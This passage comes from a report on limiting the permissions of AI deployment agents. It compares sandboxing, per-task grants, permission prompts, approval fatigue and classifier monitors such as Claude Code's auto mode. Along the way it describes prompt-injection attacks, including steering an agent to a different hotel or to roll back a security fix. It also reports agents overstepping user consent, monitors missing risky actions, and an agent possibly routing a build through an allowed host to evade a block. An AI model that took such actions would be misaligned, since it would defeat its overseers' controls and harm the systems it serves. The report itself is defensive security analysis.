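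Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, divide the work by task instead of by function. In their design, AgentSandbox, a permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals directly with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the data it needs and is removed when the task ends. An injected instruction can mislead the temporary agent but can't affect the next task unless something harmful gets through in the temporary agent's answer.

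Zhang and colleagues report that AgentSandbox kept utility high and substantially reduced privacy risks. AgentSandbox also filters everything going in and out, so the result doesn't show how much its temporary agents contributed. A company could still combine the two approaches by giving deployment its own agent and starting each release with a fresh copy of it.

### What the benchmarks leave out

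How much narrow permissions help depends heavily on how often attacks succeed without them. For every 100 attacks attempted against GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent prevented about 39 from succeeding. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it prevented about 6, reducing the success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent. In ClawGuard's version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack without ClawGuard's rules, so the rules could not lower the success rate.

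Newer models still need limits. AgentDojo's attacks date from 2024, and attackers can write new ones. More than a third of the MCPTox attacks worked on GPT-5.4 in the same set of experiments. But the newer results mean that a company can't expect Progent's 39-point improvement with a current model.

Attacks that use only permitted actions are a larger omission for deployment. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks from AgentDojo's travel tasks because they steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. The user asked for a hotel booking, so a rule about tool calls can't separate the right booking from the wrong one. Leaving these attacks out is reasonable in a test of Progent, but it means the low attack success rates don't cover similar attacks on deployment agents, which are among the most serious they face. For example, a malicious instruction to roll back a security fix uses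 the same command as a legitimate rollback.

These tests also provide little evidence about actions that are harmless individually but can be harmful together. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents, name the lack of limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems. The other is enforcement at the moment an agent acts, which Progent and ClawGuard attempt. The shop's limit of one rollback per release is a simple limit on combined actions, but it covers only one operation that somebody anticipated.

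The tasks are mostly office work. Iyer and Babu's benchmark covers email, calendars and files, and AgentDojo is similar. Yang and colleagues include infrastructure tasks, but their tools return prepared text and change nothing. ClawGuard's shell tasks change real Linux machines, though isolated ones with no customers. None of these experiments involved releasing software to a live system, where a half-finished release can cause damage that a simulated tool wouldn't reproduce.

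An attack success rate also gives every attack the same weight. Rules that block 99 unwanted emails but allow one database deletion have an attack success rate of 1 per cent. A few actions account for most of the harm a deployment agent could do, so knowing which attacks succeeded is more useful than knowing how many did.

Finally, the experiments test rules that researchers or strong models wrote, enforced by properly working software. Many real rules are worse, such as the lists of forbidden commands in which Chen and Lin found many gaps. A company that copies one of those lists will get less protection than the experiments suggest, and will have to test the list against its own agent to find out how much less.

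## What does narrow scoping cost, and when should permissions change?

The most visible drawback of narrow permissions is that they block some legitimate work. ClawGuard's rules, for example, prevented an unattended agent from completing about 11 per cent of the shell tasks it could complete without them.

If an agent keeps running into its limits, the rules may fit the job badly rather than be too strict. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. For ordinary AgentDojo tasks, it gave each defence some tool calls that the task needed and some that it didn't. It weighted the unneeded calls by harm, counting a harmless read as 1 and an irreversible payment as 27. Two defences allowed almost the same weighted share of unneeded calls, but the slightly stricter one completed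 37 percentage points more tasks.

### Upkeep and hand-overs

Fitting rules to a job takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. The work also varies by operating system. In Claude Code's sandbox, git can fetch code over SSH on Linux once the administrator allows the host, but the same command fails on macOS. Native Windows has no sandbox. The shop avoids most of these differences by giving its agent a Linux machine.

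Separate agents mean more configurations and credentials to maintain. The shop's agent has one profile and two tokens. If the shop had ten services, each with its own agent, it would have ten profiles to test after every update and 20 tokens to issue and revoke. A single agent for all ten could use one profile and two broader tokens, but one mistaken request could affect any of the services.

Hand-overs cause delays. If the support agent can't request a rollback, customers' complaints have to wait for a person. The shop takes 40 orders an hour, so a broken checkout loses about ten orders for every 15 minutes of waiting.

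When agents hand work directly to each other, each transfer needs to be checked. In auto mode, a classifier reviews a task when the main agent passes it to a subagent and again when the result comes back. The first check is needed because the main agent's instruction looks like a user request to the subagent. The second is needed because the subagent may have read hostile text while working. Surapani and colleagues note that subagents may also bring separate memories and credentials, and more chances for authority to drift.

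### Approval fatigue

Narrow scoping also burdens the people who answer permission prompts. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. Sandboxing reduces prompts by letting sandboxed commands run without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 paper, points out that such automatic approval works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

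Too many permission prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic tested people's attention. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so engineers working on a live system may well be more careful.

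Many developers say they approve agents' permission requests without careful review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners how they handle these requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The most common kind, at 36 per cent, was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools, which includes an agent's request to reach a new domain for a release.

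Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful than those who didn't. Of those who knew, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly.

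Even an attentive person may not be able to tell what a prompt permits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports examined in the paper, 31 involved prompts that told the user too little, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

### How limits erode, and how to lock them

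When a permission prompt interrupts urgent work, users may be tempted to grant a lasting exception. In a small study described in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The paper proposes restricting each saved approval to a specific boundary, such as one folder, instead of allowing every use of the tool.

According to Anthropic's usage data, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run nearly anything. In the same data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips all permission prompts.

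Excluding a program from the sandbox can do more damage than saving a rule. Suppose `shipper` fails inside the sandbox ten minutes before a sale, and a developer adds `shipper *` to the list of excluded programs. The release works, but `shipper` then runs without directory or domain limits on every later release, and developers see no error that would prompt them to remove the exception.

Claude's retries outside the sandbox need the user's approval in Manual mode, but in the mode that skips prompts they run immediately.

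Administrators can lock some of these exceptions through managed settings, but not all of them, according to Anthropic.

| What loosens the limits | Lock in managed settings | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Saved command rule | Make managed settings the only source of permission rules | Overly broad rules in the managed settings |
| Saved domain | `allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Claude's own web tools |
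| Extra readable directory | `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` | Claude's own file tools |
| Extra writable directory | No complete lock | Entries in a user's own settings |
| Program excluded from the sandbox | No complete lock | Entries in a user's own settings |
| Retry outside the sandbox | `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false` | Programs already excluded |

Turning off retries in managed settings also makes Claude Code ignore any additional writable directories and excluded programs listed in a project's files. It still accepts them from the user's settings and from a command-line option. The shop can block both sources by starting each release with a clean copy of the agent's settings and letting only the administrator edit the launch script.

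Once a company requires the sandbox in this way, a domain that a user approves with "don't ask again" goes into that user's settings and applies to every project instead of only one. An administrator should therefore lock the domain list at the same time.

OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can lead people to use less governed tools. It recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. Without that information, a developer who can't release through the agent may run `shipper` from a laptop with a far more powerful token.

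### One more domain, handled in three ways

The shop's agent had to stop a release when `shipper` began sending builds to `uploads.shop.example`, which wasn't on the agent's list of allowed domains. How the shop should respond depends on whether it assigns fixed permissions by role, issues them for each task, or relies mainly on controls outside the agent's machine.

#### Permissions fixed by role

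The shop's profile is a fixed role, so the release waits for an administrator. The main advantage of a fixed role is that it is easy to audit. Anyone can read the profile in a few minutes and, if the shop keeps old versions of the file, check what the agent could do on any earlier date.

The disadvantage is that the new permission stays, so the agent can contact the upload host during every later release, rollback and status check, even if `shipper` stops using it. Fixed lists also tend to grow, because people add an entry when its absence stops work, but nothing prompts them to remove unnecessary ones.

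#### Permissions issued for each task

OpenAI prefers temporary grants to permanently wider access. Progent's rules also cover only one request, and adding the new domain would count as an expansion that needs approval. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that a system should authorise each action when it happens instead of giving the agent broad trust at the start.

Claude Code's auto mode can already do this for domains. When the classifier grants a command an extra host, only that command can reach the host, and only while it runs. The shop's release might be a minute late, but no extra permission would remain afterward. The shop can't currently use this feature because it has locked its domain list.

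Temporary grants are harder to audit because an auditor has to work out from a log what the agent could reach at a given moment. They also require more decisions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a design that limits an agent to the operations its task requires and asks the user about anything else. If every release needs the upload host, somebody has to approve it every time, so approval fatigue returns and a tired approver might accept `collector.example` too.

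#### Freedom inside an isolated machine

Microsoft argues that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system one click at a time. Its Azure SRE Agent can therefore install packages, start programs and inspect files freely inside its virtual machine, while the controls stay outside that machine.

An agent with broader permissions might diagnose the shop's failed release faster, because it could run network tools that the shop's profile forbids. But the upload would still fail until someone outside the machine approved the new host, because Microsoft also blocks unlisted destinations. The agent would also have more ways to try to bypass the block, such as sending the build through a host already on the list.

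Microsoft's approach determines where the controls sit, but a company still has to decide how long each permission lasts. Microsoft itself issues authority for each task. The main choice is between fixed and temporary permissions, though a company can use both. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) recommend giving an agent a role that limits what it may ever do, and granting narrower permissions within that role for each step. For example, an agent with a calculator tool and an email tool would have no access to the email tool while adding up a bill.

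A deployment agent's needs rarely change, so the shop should keep its fixed list of permissions and enforce it outside the agent's machine. It could use a temporary grant for an urgent, unexpected need, such as access to an unlisted host. If the next two releases also need that host, the administrator should add it to the list.

### Who may approve a wider permission

#### A person

A person can find out things that aren't in the agent's session, such as who runs the upload host and whether the release can wait until tomorrow. But people have limited attention, and they don't solve that by writing rules that send decisions back to themselves.

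In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action and blocked about 60 per cent of the overreaching ones. For a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the rest to them. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and people approved 46 per cent of them. People in the third group wrote their own standing rules for four kinds of action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

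Those actions included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, which is much less serious than exposing a company's source code, so the percentages wouldn't apply to software releases. But when a model refers a request to a person, stopping the request still depends on that person refusing it.

The way a permission request is presented may affect how carefully people review it. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, though some of that difference must reflect preferences about how to do the work rather than concerns about safety. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve changes to deployment settings without close review. The shop could therefore present the new domain as a proposed edit to the settings file, which the administrator reviews separately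 from the release. Such requests should be rare enough for the administrator to investigate each one.

#### A fixed rule

A fixed rule produces the same result at any hour. For example, the shop could let the agent contact any host on a short list of company services during one release. A rule can also safely accept every change that only narrows access, as Progent's solver does.

However, a rule handles only what its author anticipated. If the list of company services omitted the upload host, the release would still fail, and a wildcard for all of `shop.example` would give the agent access to far too many hosts.

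#### A second model

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, which uses a model to check commands, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous ones, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product.

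The classifier makes more errors on harder cases. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a forced push.

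Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result from a separate test, in which auto mode missed 81 per cent of the risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and involved building and running software systems, which is close to a deployment agent's job. Many of the missed actions were file edits, which auto mode allows inside a project without running the classifier, so the classifier's own miss rate may be lower.

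The upload host would also be difficult for the classifier to judge. Anthropic says the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not command output. This keeps injected text away from it. But the name `uploads.shop.example` appears only in `shipper`'s output, so the classifier couldn't tell whether `shipper` needed the host or the agent had made it up.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, so at the shop a second model may refuse a request for wider permissions or refer it to the administrator, but shouldn't grant it. The administrator has to choose this arrangement explicitly because interactive Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

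When nobody is available to ask during a release, auto mode ends the session after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The deployment service must therefore be able to handle a release that stops halfway.

### Taking permissions away

Permissions rarely shrink unless someone looks for the unnecessary ones. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test for the rules that coding agents follow. The test runs a task with its full permissions, then again with one permission removed. If the task still succeeds, the test flags that permission as suspicious.

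The shop could do this every few months on its spare machine, removing one entry at a time and running a complete release and rollback after each removal. The tests have to include rare tasks, or the administrator may remove a permission that is needed only in an emergency.

### When to use fewer agents, or none

A read-only task on public data hardly justifies a separate agent. If the shop wants an agent to answer questions about its published help pages, it can add that job to another low-risk agent, but not to the deployment agent, which would then have to read strangers' questions. Read-only access to private data is riskier because an agent that reads customer records can leak them, even though 98.1 per cent of practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds.

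Splitting an agent also achieves little if the new agents read the same material. Suppose one job checks the status of releases and another writes reports on them, and both read only the build logs. A shared agent has one input and two actions, so it has two input-action pairs. Two separate agents have one pair each, so the total is still two. Splitting could still be useful if one job needed a much more powerful credential.

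Sometimes a team doesn't need an agent. Conventional software normally stops when its input falls outside its rules, as OpenAI points out, whereas an agent may improvise. If a team can write down every step of a release and what to do when each one fails, it should put those steps in a script. Del Rosario and colleagues also accept plain code for carrying out a plan, and such code costs less to run because it needs fewer model calls.

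The shop's normal release is simple enough for a script. An agent is more useful when something goes wrong, because it can read an unfamiliar error and explain it. The shop could give the release tokens to the script and only the logs and release notes to the agent. A hidden instruction in a release note could still corrupt the agent's report, but the agent could not start a release or a rollback. If `shipper` needed a new domain, the script would fail just as the agent did, but the agent could still tell the administrator which host was missing.
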